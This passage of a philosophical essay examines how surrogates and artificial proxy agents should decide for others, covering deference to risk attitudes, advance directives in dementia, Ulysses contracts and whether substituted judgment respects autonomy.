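| | Strain 1 | Strain 2 | Strain 3 |
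|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Ivy 2, Tom 0 | Ivy 2, Tom 10 | Ivy 2, Tom 0 |
| Plan B | Ivy 2, Tom 0 | Ivy 10, Tom 2 | Ivy 0, Tom 2 |

Both patients value every year equally and have the risk function r(p) = p². For Ivy, Plan A is worth 2 and Plan B about 1.78, because Plan B might leave her with nothing. For Tom, Plan A is worth about 1.11 and Plan B about 0.89. He risks getting nothing under either plan, so he prefers Plan A, which has the larger possible gain. A deferential doctor therefore chooses Plan A for both patients.

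But whichever strain it is, the two plans produce the same numbers of extra years and differ at most in who gets which. Now suppose that Plan B also gives each patient one more month under every strain. Ivy and Tom still prefer Plan A, but if it doesn't matter which of them gets the longer life, Plan B is certain to turn out better. The philosopher Simon Blessenohl showed in 2020 that deferring to individual risk attitudes can lead to such conflicts, and Mogensen gives a similar example with lottery tickets. The conflict can't arise for Helen's brother, because he decides only for Helen, and her risk function will never favour an option that is certain to turn out worse for her.

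Mogensen uses this conflict against two arguments about future generations. Buchak argues that we should apply her cautious default to future generations because we can't know their attitudes to risk, and concludes that decisions such as climate policy should be very risk-averse. Richard Pettigrew argues that a similar principle gives people who want the greatest total well-being reason to favour human extinction, because humanity's survival could go terribly wrong. He takes this as a reason to doubt that way of setting priorities, not as advice to pursue extinction.

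Mogensen objects that respecting people's risk attitudes means considering what each person's own prospects are worth to them, as the deferential doctor does. Pettigrew instead applies a cautious attitude to the group's total well-being. He replies that agents need to justify only their choice of risk function to the people affected, and can then apply it to that total. But in the original table, without the extra month, both plans give the same totals under every strain, so every risk function ranks them equally. A doctor who chose Plan B could hardly claim that this calculation respected Ivy's and Tom's attitudes, since those attitudes make no difference to it.

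Considering each person's prospects doesn't work well for the distant future either. Our choices affect who will exist, and Mogensen argues that a gamble has no defined value for someone who exists in only some of its outcomes. If he is right, respecting others' risk attitudes gives us little guidance about the distant future.

### Whose probabilities?

A similar question arises about whose beliefs the agent should use. Suppose Helen is risk-neutral but thinks Treatment 2 carries a 20% chance of losing 18 years, when the best evidence puts it at 10%. The expected loss by her estimate is 3.6 years, so she would choose Treatment 1, just as a cautious woman with accurate beliefs would. If her brother adopts her risk attitude but relies on the best evidence, he might choose differently from her.

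He should normally correct her estimate, as he would her other mistaken beliefs, unless he is following substituted judgment and imagines her choosing with the mistake. But her attitude to risk isn't an attempt to describe the world, so better evidence about the treatments can't show that it is wrong.

The principal's probabilities still matter as evidence. If Helen is a doctor who has treated this condition for years, her estimate may be better than her brother's. Some philosophers also think that people with the same evidence can rationally assign different probabilities to the same outcome. If specialists who have read the same trials give estimates between 10% and 20%, her brother has no single correct figure to put in place of hers, and it seems reasonable to use the estimate she trusted.

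People's beliefs can also conflict when an agent acts for several of them, as John Broome showed in 1987. Suppose two risk-neutral friends want their agent to arrange a £10 bet between them on tomorrow's weather. One thinks rain is 70% likely and the other thinks it is 30% likely, so each expects to gain £4. If arranging the bet costs them £1 each, both still want it, although together they are certain to lose £2. The agent can point out that the friends can't both be right about the odds, whereas Ivy and Tom may not be making any mistake.

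### What people do when they choose for others

In experiments, people are not consistently bolder or more cautious when choosing for others than when choosing for themselves. Pavel Atanasov's meta-analysis of 28 results from 18 studies, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people*, found slightly more caution for others (d = 0.15, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect), but only where people could lose something. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019), a larger meta-analysis of 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants, found no overall difference.

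An average near zero can hide differences that cancel out. In financial decisions, Batteux and colleagues found that people took fewer risks for themselves than for others when choosing between gains, but more when choosing between losses. This fits the idea that people's choices are closer to risk-neutral when they won't feel the result. *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2017) reports an earlier experiment that also supports this idea. Pairs of friends chose between sure sums and chances of £100 for themselves, each other and a stranger. Their choices were closest to risk-neutral for the stranger and much the same for a friend as for themselves. Most surrogates are relatives or friends, so this near-neutral attitude may be rare among them.

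Individuals aren't very consistent either. In *Risk taking on behalf of others*, about a third of participants took more risk with another person's money than with their own and about a third took less, but only 3% leaned the same way in all three tasks. The most relevant finding for deference, as Thoma reports it, is from Polman and Wu's (2020) review, *Decision making for others involving risk*: people's predictions of what others would choose were largely unrelated to what they chose on those people's behalf. Helen's brother might therefore predict correctly that she would choose the safe option and still choose a risky one for her.

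In most such experiments, choosing for someone else costs participants nothing, so selfish participants have no reason to think hard about it. In *I Choose For You*, Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026) made the choice costly. For each of 267 participants, they first found a sure sum and a lottery that the participant liked equally for themselves. Each participant then decided how much of their own money they valued as much as a stranger receiving a scaled-up version of the sure sum, and did the same for the lottery. Participants who valued the stranger's sure sum more than the stranger's lottery were more cautious for the stranger than for themselves.

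Of the four-fifths of participants who were not simply selfish, 45% were more cautious for the stranger when the lottery had a 50% chance of paying out, and 24% were more cautious for themselves. The usual costless method gave the opposite result for the same lottery, with 60% more cautious for themselves. How cautious people were for themselves didn't predict how cautious they were for the stranger.

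The costly method predicted participants' later choices better, but it may measure something besides caution. Agranov and colleagues cite an earlier study by Christine Exley, which found that people use the risk that a charity won't benefit as an excuse to give less. Someone who gives up less for a stranger's lottery may be making the same excuse. A relative choosing between two treatments usually isn't paying for either, so the costless method may be closer to their situation. Since participants knew nothing about the stranger's own attitude to risk, the experiment can't show whether people would defer to it.

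### Artificial agents

A machine can make the same kind of decision for thousands of people. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma calls the question of whom it acts for the "moral proxy problem". It might stand in for each user, or for the designers and regulators who can control all its decisions at once. The choice matters because the risk in a single decision can look alarming, but quite different when many such decisions are considered together.

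In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would save the one, and she thinks this is neither irrational nor immoral. But suppose a designer has to settle a hundred independent cases like this at once. Always choosing the safe option saves 100 people. Always taking the risk saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. To the designer, the safe policy looks unreasonably cautious.

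Suppose a hospital system chooses for 10,000 patients like Helen, whose risks are independent. With Treatment 1, they lose 20,000 years of life in total. With Treatment 2, they lose about 18,000, and almost certainly fewer than with Treatment 1. But about 1,000 patients will lose 18 years each under Treatment 2, and if all 10,000 are as cautious as Helen, they would all have refused the gamble. The designer's view seems right for a rescue service, whose job is to save as many people as it can. It is harder to defend for a system that claims to act for each patient, because the years it saves don't go to the patients who lose 18. When one person faces many small risks, however, a risk-neutral agent is likely to leave that person better off, and even a cautious principal may accept it.

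Clatterbuck and colleagues at Rethink Priorities describe two models for artificial agents. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's risk attitude. An off-the-shelf tool has a risk attitude that its developers have set or limited, and users choose from a menu. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this menu to the conservative, moderate and aggressive portfolios offered to ordinary investors. In one set, the aggressive portfolio returned an average of 10.0% a year with a worst loss of 44.4%, while the conservative one returned 8.1% with a worst loss of 14.0%. The developers of a travel assistant could similarly publish how often users of its cautious and bold versions miss flights and how long they wait at airports.

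With a menu, the developer can defer to users somewhat without measuring anyone's attitude to risk precisely. Such attitudes are difficult to measure. Clatterbuck and colleagues find that hypothetical choices don't predict real ones well and that different methods give inconsistent results. They suggest that after a bad outcome the agent could tell the user how likely it had been and ask whether to keep making such decisions. This is a good way to separate a user's view of the risk from disappointment with the result, but it requires a user who can answer, so it wouldn't help Helen.

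A proxy agent also has to set aside any risk attitude of its own. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tested six language models and 100 people on steering a drone, sorting patients by urgency and investing money. They measured how boldly each acted at a given level of perceived risk. Five of the six models kept almost the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks, and the models' attitudes spanned a narrower range than the people's. If a model acts on its own attitude instead of the user's, it is likely to match very cautious or very bold users worst.

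Instructions can change a model's attitude to risk. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) gave Llama 3.3, an open model, eight written personas ranging from cautious to bold, and the model's risk-taking in a foraging game rose steadily with the persona's boldness. But a proxy has to match a particular person, and *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) warns that models don't always follow an assigned persona consistently, especially when its preferences are unusual, and may act out a stereotype instead. A model told that Helen is "cautious" might refuse every gamble, including ones she would gladly have taken. Her doctors would do better to give it examples of risks she accepted and refused, and check its predictions against other choices of hers that it hasn't seen.

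## When the person's values have changed

People's values change over their lives, and an agent should normally follow the latest ones. As Phillips and Wendler point out, doctors don't respect a competent 60-year-old by treating her according to what she valued at 30. The agent's decision is harder when an illness has both changed someone's values and taken away her ability to decide.

Edith, a retired judge, prized her intellect above everything else. At 68, healthy and well informed, she signed an instruction for doctors not to prolong her life if she developed dementia, because she thought such a life degrading. She is now 79 and has had Alzheimer's disease for six years. She doesn't remember the instruction and can't follow her daughter's explanation of it. She enjoys music and company and rarely seems distressed. Now she has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure, and her daughter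 has to decide whether to allow them.

Each standard gives two answers, depending on whether her daughter applies it to the earlier Edith or the present one.

| | The earlier Edith | The present Edith |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted judgment | Refuse: with her old values, she would choose as she did at 68 | Accept: with capacity and her present tastes, she would probably want to go on |
| Best-interest standard | Refuse, if these years make her life worse as a whole | Accept: the coming years will probably be pleasant |
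| Endorsed judgment | Refuse: she stood behind a life of the mind | Accept, if she still values the people around her |

English law requires her daughter to consider past and present wishes, but doesn't rank them. Choosing a standard doesn't settle the case either.

### Dworkin's case for the earlier wishes

Dworkin has one argument about Edith's well-being and another about her autonomy. According to Jaworska's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first relies on his distinction between experiential and critical interests. Others can serve a person's past critical interest, such as one in achievement or integrity, even when the person no longer feels it. If a sailor cared about preserving his wooden boat, people can look after it for his sake after he dies. But there is no point in giving a grown woman the dolls she enjoyed as a child.

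Dworkin also holds that people's most important interests are the ones they defined for themselves while autonomous. Edith did this when she decided that years of dementia would spoil the life she had made. He thinks someone with her condition can no longer revise that view or form new critical interests. Since she is still the same person, the old interest is still hers, and it outweighs her enjoyment of music and company. On this argument, it is better for Edith herself if her daughter refuses the antibiotics.

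In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) argues that we should respect even a person's bad decisions because autonomy lets people shape their lives by their own character and convictions. He rejects the alternative explanation, that people usually know their own interests best, because it can't account for why we let someone smoke when he himself thinks he shouldn't, or let a patient give up treatment so that others can have it. Shaping a life requires a general ability to see particular decisions as part of a whole life. Someone with serious dementia has lost this ability, even if she can still handle a few simple choices, so autonomy gives Edith's daughter no reason to follow Edith's present wishes. It does give her daughter a reason to follow the instruction, because Edith was shaping her life when she wrote it. Dworkin calls this precedent autonomy.

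Dworkin defends the idea with the example of a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood even if he later begs for it. If the man is competent when he pleads for blood because he finds he wants to live, Dworkin would give it to him, even knowing that the man will be appalled tomorrow. But if an accident has left the man temporarily deranged and he demands blood, Dworkin would refuse, because a deranged demand is not a new exercise of autonomy and can't cancel the earlier decision. Dworkin accepts that this has "austere consequences" for people with dementia. If Edith begged for treatment, doctors might be unable to deny her, but they would violate her autonomy by giving in.

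The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Witness will recover and have to live with what his doctors did, while Edith won't recover. Dworkin says the Witness's recovery matters only because it confirms that he never changed his mind while competent. But suppose he would never recover, and could live contentedly for twenty years without thinking about his old religion. Many people who would withhold the blood in the original case will hesitate in this one, which suggests that they were relying on his recovery.

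Precedent autonomy is also limited to patients who actually made a past decision about the circumstances they are now in. Dworkin denies that relatives can replace such a decision by working out what would best suit the patient's earlier character. Precedent autonomy therefore can't justify what happened to Earle Spring, a 78-year-old man with dementia who could have lived for five more years on dialysis. In 1980 the highest court of Massachusetts allowed his family to stop the treatment because his wife and son said he would have wanted that. Dresser, in *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients* (1986), notes that the court cited no clear evidence of his earlier wishes and that he had accepted dialysis while apparently competent. According to press reports, he had also told his nurses he wanted to live.

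### Dresser's case for the present patient

Dresser thinks even a clear instruction shouldn't decide what happens to Edith, because what is good for a patient depends on what she is capable of now. Edith can no longer value having made a decision at 68, so she would gain nothing if her daughter followed it, and she would lose her life. Dresser wants the law to adopt a standard of "present best interests", under which Edith would get the antibiotics.

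The same standard can count against treatment. Someone who once asked for everything possible may now find treatment so painful that stopping would be better for her. In a 1985 case, *In re Conroy*, New Jersey's Supreme Court said that doctors should keep treating such a patient if she had asked to be kept alive in spite of any pain. Dresser objects to this for the same reason she objects to letting Edith die.

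Dworkin can reply that an agent can still serve a past interest, as people do when they look after the dead sailor's boat. But looking after the boat takes nothing from the sailor, whereas Edith's daughter would have to deprive her of years she would enjoy. Dworkin still needs to show that the old interest matters more than those years.

Edith may also have been wrong about what dementia would be like. Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, cites research showing that people often overestimate how much illness and injury will reduce their well-being, and says that patients with dementia often adapt to a very different life. Whether this undermines Edith's instruction depends on why she gave it. If she expected to be frightened and miserable, her daughter can discount the instruction because it rested on a false belief. If she thought the life would be degrading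 even if she were happy, her happiness now doesn't show that she was wrong. Even in that case, Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, would set aside some instructions to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

Dresser's view is less convincing in smaller matters. Andrew Franklin-Hall (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2024) describes Mr Amato, who has Alzheimer's and lives fairly contentedly in a care home. He walks around half-dressed and has little privacy, and the staff don't intervene because he doesn't seem to mind. His children know that he used to think modesty and privacy essential to a dignified life. If only his present interests count, they have no grounds to complain on his behalf. Yet his dignity still seems to matter even though he no longer notices it, which suggests that his earlier values count for something.

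### Jaworska's case for anyone who can still value

Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), accepts most of Dworkin's ideas but denies that people with dementia have always lost the capacity for autonomy or for new critical interests. Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines the ability to hold values with the ability to act on them, and Alzheimer's often destroys the ability to act first. Jaworska thinks the ability to hold values is enough to give a person's present outlook authority, and that the agent's job is to supply the ability to act on those values.

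Jaworska also thinks a person can value things without having a view of their whole life. People value something if they think it would be a mistake to stop caring about it and can usually give some reason why it is good. So Edith's daughter needs to find out what music and company mean to her mother. If Edith merely enjoys them, as she enjoys a warm bath, she doesn't meet Jaworska's threshold for valuing, and the old instruction may still govern. But if she saves a friend a seat at lunch, worries when he is late and says that nobody should eat alone, she has values of her own, and they support giving her the antibiotics.

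Jaworska's view can also count against prolonging a life. One of her cases is Mr O'Connor, a deeply religious man who had always thought it unacceptable to withhold lifesaving treatment. Alzheimer's eroded his beliefs, and now, grieving for his wife, he says he is ready to die. Anyone who sides with the present Edith only because doing so keeps her alive will have trouble explaining why Mr O'Connor's present values shouldn't count too.

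In later work, Jaworska lowers the threshold to the capacity to care about something in a sustained way. She also argues that a patient below the threshold may have an interest in survival that outweighs the earlier person's wishes. A period of dementia at the end can do only limited damage to the story of an otherwise successful life, whereas the present patient stands to lose everything. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin sets a still lower threshold. She thinks the ability to control one's experiences through one's own choices is an important part of autonomy and deserves protection in anyone who has it. *Advance decisions in dementia* argues that patients with dementia keep some right to decide because of the "sense of liberty" it gives them.

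### Did she change her mind?

Jaworska treats Edith much like anyone else whose values have changed. Franklin-Hall thinks this ignores how the change happened. If Edith could still understand why she had prized her intellect, she would be answerable for no longer doing so (it would make sense to ask her why), and her new outlook would replace the old one. Because she can't, the disease has changed her values without her revising them. Franklin-Hall concludes that the old value is still hers, alongside any new ones.

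Franklin-Hall also finds it odd to use a single threshold, where a person's earlier wishes count only if she no longer cares about anything. Ms Bell, who has dementia, happily gives neighbours the heirlooms she once wanted to keep in the family. At 85 she still cares about pleasing people, so on Jaworska's view her earlier wish doesn't count. If by 88 she no longer cares about anything, it counts again. Franklin-Hall avoids this by considering each value separately.

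When old and new values conflict, Franklin-Hall recommends imagining the person just before the illness began. Edith's daughter would imagine her mother at that point, watching the present Edith with sympathy and knowing she is about to become her, and ask what she would want. The earlier Edith can learn that she was wrong to expect misery, but she might also be horrified to see herself humming along to the radio. Franklin-Hall admits that the test favours the earlier outlook, but says only someone without the impairment can consider both. He doesn't claim to settle matters of life and death. An agent might reasonably follow the test over clothes and heirlooms, where the present person loses little, but refuse to follow it when that would mean letting a contented woman die.

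### Is she still the same person?

Dresser's 1986 article also suggests a more radical reason to ignore the instruction: the woman who signed it may no longer exist. Many philosophers think a person survives through psychological connections, such as continuing memories, beliefs and intentions. Derek Parfit held that these connections come in degrees. If hardly any connect the judge to the present Edith, the judge may have had no more right to refuse antibiotics for her than a stranger would. Dworkin accepts that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if identity didn't survive dementia, but he believes it does.

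Phillips and Wendler think the problem has little practical relevance. An illness would have to damage the brain enough to destroy one person but leave enough working for a different person to emerge, which they consider exceptionally rare. Few people would accept the consequences of the appeal to identity, either. If Edith is now a different person, the judge's house and pension belong to someone who has died, and the judge's daughter is visiting a stranger.

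Even if identity were lost, that might not settle the case. Buchanan and Brock think that if the later individual is no longer a person, the earlier one has something like a property right over what happens to the later one, as people do over their own corpses. This is hard to accept, because the later individual, unlike a corpse, can still enjoy music. Jeff McMahan accepts that the same individual survives but argues that weak psychological ties give the two Ediths little reason for special concern about each other. He still sides with the earlier Edith, because her interests belong to the longer and more unified part of the life. Jaworska replies that he underestimates how strong a patient's interest in continuing to live can be.

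### Binding a later self

Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, and told them to ignore his pleas for release. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. Psychiatrists face the same question with "Ulysses contracts". Suppose Farah has bipolar disorder. In each of three manic episodes she refused treatment and spent her savings, and each time she recovered she was horrified by what she had done. While well, she makes a Ulysses contract, instructing her doctors to treat her next time even if she refuses. Bell observes in *Thwarting the diseased will* that such a contract is meant to thwart the person's expected future wishes, whereas most advance instructions are meant to carry out a person's wishes.

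If Farah has lost capacity by the time she refuses, her doctors can reason as Dworkin does about the deranged Witness. But she wants them to act early, when she might still pass a capacity test. Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, reply that competence comes in degrees, so she may be less competent than when she wrote the contract even if she passes. Reduced competence alone can't justify overriding her refusal, since patients are also less competent when tired, and doctors can't override every tired patient's refusal. Standing and Lawlor add that patients could remain free to change or cancel their contracts later. *Protecting autonomy as authenticity using Ulysses contracts* (2005) justifies these contracts differently, as protecting a person's authenticity rather than her control over herself. This fits endorsed judgment, because Farah has repeatedly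 rejected what she does when manic.

Farah also has advantages that Edith lacked. She knows both states from experience, treatment will restore her ability to decide, and she can then tell her doctors whether they did the right thing. These are better reasons to follow her earlier wishes than the fact that they came first.

Conflicts between selves also arise without mental illness. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) describes a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down, despite his pleas, while a blacksmith burns his wound closed. He also considers a woman who asks her doctor before labour to withhold anaesthetic even if she later begs for it. Ahab will probably be glad to have survived, and the woman may be glad to have managed without anaesthetic. But her earlier and later selves are not in pain, so it seems unfair to let them overrule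 the self who is. If she understands her situation and asks for relief during labour, she is like the competent Witness, and her doctor should give it to her. The case for overruling Ahab is stronger, because his life is at stake and terror may have left him unable to weigh that against a few moments of agony.

Parfit's case of a young Russian socialist, which Dresser retells, is about values that change without pain or panic. The young man expects to inherit land and signs a document giving it to the peasants, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, and tells her to regard any later self without his ideals as somebody else. Dresser doubts that the wife should be bound by a promise to someone who no longer exists when her present husband has so much to lose. A simpler reason for doubt is that the older man can presumably still understand his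 youthful ideals and explain why he gave them up, so on Franklin-Hall's view he has really changed his mind. His wife may still feel bound by her promise, but she can't claim that he still holds the young man's values. Franklin-Hall's *Binding the Self* uses the same idea of answerability to discuss Ulysses contracts.

### When the decision will change the person

Sometimes the agent's choice affects which values the principal will have afterwards. Suppose Ruth's operation would get her home but leave her unable to walk, and she has always said she couldn't bear that. The research on adaptation suggests that in two years she might be glad to be alive. Her present values favour refusing, and the values she would develop favour accepting. But she will develop those values only if her son agrees to the operation. If he refuses, she will die and so can't later regret his decision. An agent who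 relied only on later approval would therefore have to accept almost any treatment that patients eventually come to terms with.

As with Thomas's operation, later approval can't guide the choice when the principal would be content either way. Suppose Omar is unconscious after a series of seizures, and either of two drugs would control them. One would make him placid and devoted to his family, and the other restless and ambitious. He would be glad of whichever he got. His brother, who is choosing for him, has to start from what Omar values now, including which of these people he would be willing to become. If Omar has always dreaded losing his ambition, that counts against the first drug, even though he wouldn't miss his ambition after taking it.

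But present values shouldn't always prevail, because people learn from experience. Franklin-Hall argues that you should try to adopt your later judgment now if you expect to be better placed to make it, and disregard it if you expect to be worse placed. His example of an ordinary change of values is Don, who meant never to marry but is now very happy with a wife and child. Don finds his old outlook alien, but he can still see what appealed to him about it. After two years in a wheelchair, Ruth too could remember why she had dreaded it and explain what she had got wrong. Her son can treat that likely change of mind as evidence now. He couldn't do the same if a drug would make her content by destroying her ability to understand why walking had mattered.

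Changes in values during dementia are harder to classify. The philosopher Emily Walsh argues that living with dementia may be a "transformative experience", so we can't assume that a patient's new preferences come from her failing faculties. Edith may have discovered how good it is to sit with friends and listen to music, which she never had time to learn as a busy judge. Franklin-Hall agrees that such experience matters, but thinks we may sometimes be able to tell what caused a change. If Edith had begun to value company more while she could still discuss her old life, her daughter would have good evidence that Edith had learned something. If the change came only after Edith had forgotten that life, her daughter may never know what caused it.

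## Whether a faithful choice respects autonomy

Suppose Ruth's son imagines her in the right conditions, correctly predicts that she would accept the operation, and agrees to it. His decision has perfect fidelity, meaning that it matches the one she would have made. Many writers would say that he has also respected her autonomy, and this is the usual reason for preferring substituted judgment to the best-interest standard.

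The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the idea behind this defence: when a patient can't decide, we can still respect his autonomy by reconstructing the decision he would have made. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Respecting someone's autonomy means following their decisions about their own life.
2. For someone without capacity, there is a decision they would have made if able.
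3. Following that decision has the same value as following one they really made.

If all three are true, substituted judgment respects the autonomy of people who can't decide. Often there is a decision the person would have made, though not always, as the case of John Storar showed. The weak point is the claim that following this hypothetical decision has the same value as following one the person actually made.

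### Why we let people decide

Broström and Johansson test this claim against the usual reasons for letting people make their own decisions. People often enjoy being in charge and hate being overruled, but an unconscious woman feels neither. A patient with dementia may feel both, but her feelings depend on what she wants now, not on what she would want if she had capacity. Parents also let children choose so that they get better at choosing, but Ruth gets no practice when her son decides for her.

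People also tend to know their own interests best, but Ruth's son can't draw on her knowledge directly. He has to guess what she would conclude from it, and he may find that no easier than working out what is good for her. If he chooses the operation and it goes badly, he is also responsible for the choice, as Ruth would have been had she made it herself. That is true even if she would have chosen the same thing.

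Perhaps deciding for oneself is good in itself, and following the decision a person would have made achieves a lesser version of the same good. Broström and Johansson reply that a small change can destroy a value completely. For example, singing that is almost in tune is often unbearable. They add that if a doctor decided for a competent patient exactly as the patient would have decided, we would call it paternalistic, not a slightly weaker form of respect.

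This comparison is weaker than it seems, because the doctor took a decision away from the competent patient, whereas nobody takes one away from Ruth while she is unconscious. Following Ruth's hypothetical choice could therefore still have some value. But Broström and Johansson claim only that supporters of the defence need to argue for it, and they are right about that.

Broström and Johansson also discuss another explanation of why real choices matter, from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. He holds that competent people have the authority to demand that others respect their choices, whether or not this benefits them. An unconscious woman can't make that demand. Brudney makes a similar point in a remark that Phillips and Wendler quote: "The will is not in the picture." Ruth needs a surrogate because she can't exercise her will.

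Predicting what someone wants is also not the same as predicting their consent, as *Proxy consent to clinical research participation* points out. Ruth might want the operation and still refuse to sign the form until the surgeon had answered her questions. Her wanting the operation doesn't give the surgeon the permission needed to perform it.

### Choosing who decides

Ruth might have signed a document naming her son as her decision-maker. *Moral authority and proxy decision-making* poses a dilemma for the view that this passes her authority to him, so that his decisions deserve the same respect as hers. If his authority is weaker than hers was, doctors have less of a duty to obey him, and something other than her autonomy must explain why they should. If it is just as strong, it presumably includes her power to appoint someone else. He could then name his wife, who could name her brother,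 and a man Ruth has never met could end up deciding about her operation.

One reply is that Ruth can give authority to her son alone, just as someone can lend a friend a car without letting the friend lend it to others. His authority is more limited than hers, but it still comes from a decision she really made, so doctors who ignored him would be ignoring her choice of who decides.

Letting her son decide because she appointed him respects her autonomy even if he chooses something she wouldn't have chosen. Some people want their surrogates to have that freedom. *Proxy consent to clinical research participation* cites studies in which people were willing to let a surrogate depart somewhat from their stated preferences about taking part in research. Her appointment of her son is therefore a good reason to let him decide, but it doesn't show that he respects her autonomy by choosing what she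 would have chosen.

### Liberty and living by one's values

Phillips and Wendler agree with Brudney that an unconscious patient has no will for a surrogate to obey, but think the surrogate can still respect her autonomy. In their view, autonomy includes both liberty, which protects a competent person's own decisions, and having your life follow your own values and plans.

Suppose an ambulance brings in an unconscious man with a head injury who has left no instructions. Leaving him on a trolley in the corridor would avoid interfering with him, but it wouldn't respect his liberty, because he has no control over his treatment for his doctors to respect. They can still treat him in a way that fits the life he wanted. Phillips and Wendler call this a kind of indirect control, as opposed to the direct control an advance instruction would have given him.

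In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch similarly distinguishes sovereignty, which is having the final say over one's own affairs, from non-alienation, which is living in line with one's own deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can't give Ruth the final say, but it can matter for keeping her life in line with her commitments. In *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, Enoch (2022) assumes that people's lives are better, other things being equal, when shaped by their own values and choices. Ruth can't make new choices after she loses consciousness, but her values can still shape what happens to her.

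This saves part of the standard defence, but it doesn't help substituted judgment much. If the aim is to keep Ruth's life in line with what she cares about, her hypothetical choice matters only as evidence of what she cares about. Such a choice can conflict with a person's commitments, as it does for Ben. A friend who enters him in the tournament isn't deferring to Ben's final say, because Ben hasn't said anything, and isn't serving Ben's commitments either, because Ben rejects his own taste for poker. When substituted and endorsed judgment disagree, the appeal to autonomy therefore favours endorsed judgment.

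A defender of substituted judgment could reply that some people want others to decide for them as they would have decided themselves, flaws included. But if Ben endorses that wish, the friend should also take it into account under endorsed judgment.

### Is it still autonomy?

Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, denies that giving someone the right treatment is enough to respect their autonomy, and argues that extending agency beyond a person's own decisions causes problems in ordinary medicine. In the main example, as Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) retell it in their reply, *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, a doctor secretly gives a competent woman a placebo, reasonably assuming she would prefer it. Annoni argues that if treatment that fits a patient's values respects her autonomy when she is unconscious, it should also do so when she is awake, so the doctor would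 be respecting this woman's autonomy. Annoni thinks the broader idea of autonomy must be wrong because the doctor is plainly deceiving her.

Earp and colleagues answer that respecting autonomy takes different forms in different circumstances. A competent patient's current choice has priority, and deceiving her undermines that choice even if the treatment fits her values well. If she can't choose, her doctors should look for an advance instruction, and then for evidence of her values. This respects the autonomy she once had. Earp and colleagues place it on a spectrum, above relying only on other people's view of her interests and below following her own competent decision.

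They are right about the placebo. It might suit the woman's values perfectly and still wrong her, because her doctor could have asked her. Their other argument is weaker. They say that requiring explicit, specific, first-person consent would rule out accepted practices such as advance instructions, broad consent to store tissue for research, repeat prescriptions and emergency treatment of unconscious patients. In the first three, the patient has usually agreed to something, if only in general terms. Emergency treatment doesn't need prior agreement, but doctors can justify it by the patient's need for care. So none of these practices shows that a purely hypothetical decision has authority.

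The spectrum also puts liberty and fit with a person's values on one scale, though they are different things. If the woman who regrets her fear of needles is awake and refuses the drip, doctors who accept her refusal respect her liberty, although the refusal doesn't fit her values. If she is unconscious and her surrogate accepts the drip, her treatment fits her values, but she has no say in it. Saying what each situation lacks is more helpful than deciding which involves more autonomy.

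Annoni suggests that predicting a patient's choices can serve purposes other than respecting autonomy, such as honouring her unique identity and easing the burden on her surrogate. Earp and colleagues agree that honouring her identity matters. Broström and Johansson had earlier made a similar suggestion, comparing substituted judgment to choosing a funeral hymn that a dead friend would have liked. Choosing the hymn recognises who the friend was, even though nobody thinks the dead have a right to run their own affairs.

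On this view, an exact match matters less. Broström and Johansson think it may be enough for a surrogate to have good reasons for the choice and to avoid anything the patient would never have accepted. But the comparison has limits, because choosing a hymn harms nobody. If a Jehovah's Witness dies after his surrogate refuses blood for him, a gesture of recognition seems a poor justification. The surrogate needs to be able to say that it mattered to the patient himself to live and die by his faith.

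### The paradigm case mistake

Even if following a patient's values is important, it may matter more for some patients than for others. In 2025 Brudney described the "paradigm case mistake". Moore and colleagues explain that the paradigm case is a lifelong Jehovah's Witness, and the mistake is to give every patient's hypothetical choice, even a recent convert's, as much authority as his. Brudney suspects that people make this mistake partly because a rule that always puts the hypothetical choice first is easier for clinicians.

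Moore and colleagues found the published responses ambivalent. Some commentators still insisted on working out what the patient would have wanted and doing it. Sulmasy and Snyder criticise this approach as falsely accurate and certain. According to Moore and colleagues, only John Lantos fully accepted that much of the uncertainty would remain even if people communicated their values better. Weiss Goitiandia and Batten added that clinicians and surrogates struggle both to discover a patient's values and to turn them into decisions.

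While the convert was competent, he could have refused blood a week after joining the religion, and his doctors would have had to accept it. Phillips and Wendler's distinction explains why his view loses force once he is unconscious. A refusal he made while competent would have counted because the decision was his. If he never refused, his likely refusal counts only to the extent that it expresses something he cared about. For the same reason, Brudney's measures shouldn't weaken a refusal that the convert actually signed.

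Moore and colleagues wonder whether it is valuable for families and clinicians to struggle with the question together, even if they can't answer it accurately. The struggle may show that the patient mattered to them. But a family can struggle with the decision and still agree to something she would have hated, and she would presumably have cared more about the result than about their struggle.

### Does it matter how the agent reached the answer?

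Suppose 80 out of 100 women with Ruth's background would accept the operation, and so would Ruth. A hospital computer recommends it because of that figure, while her son recommends it because he remembers why she went through chemotherapy. Both recommendations match what she would choose, but only her son's is based on her reasons.

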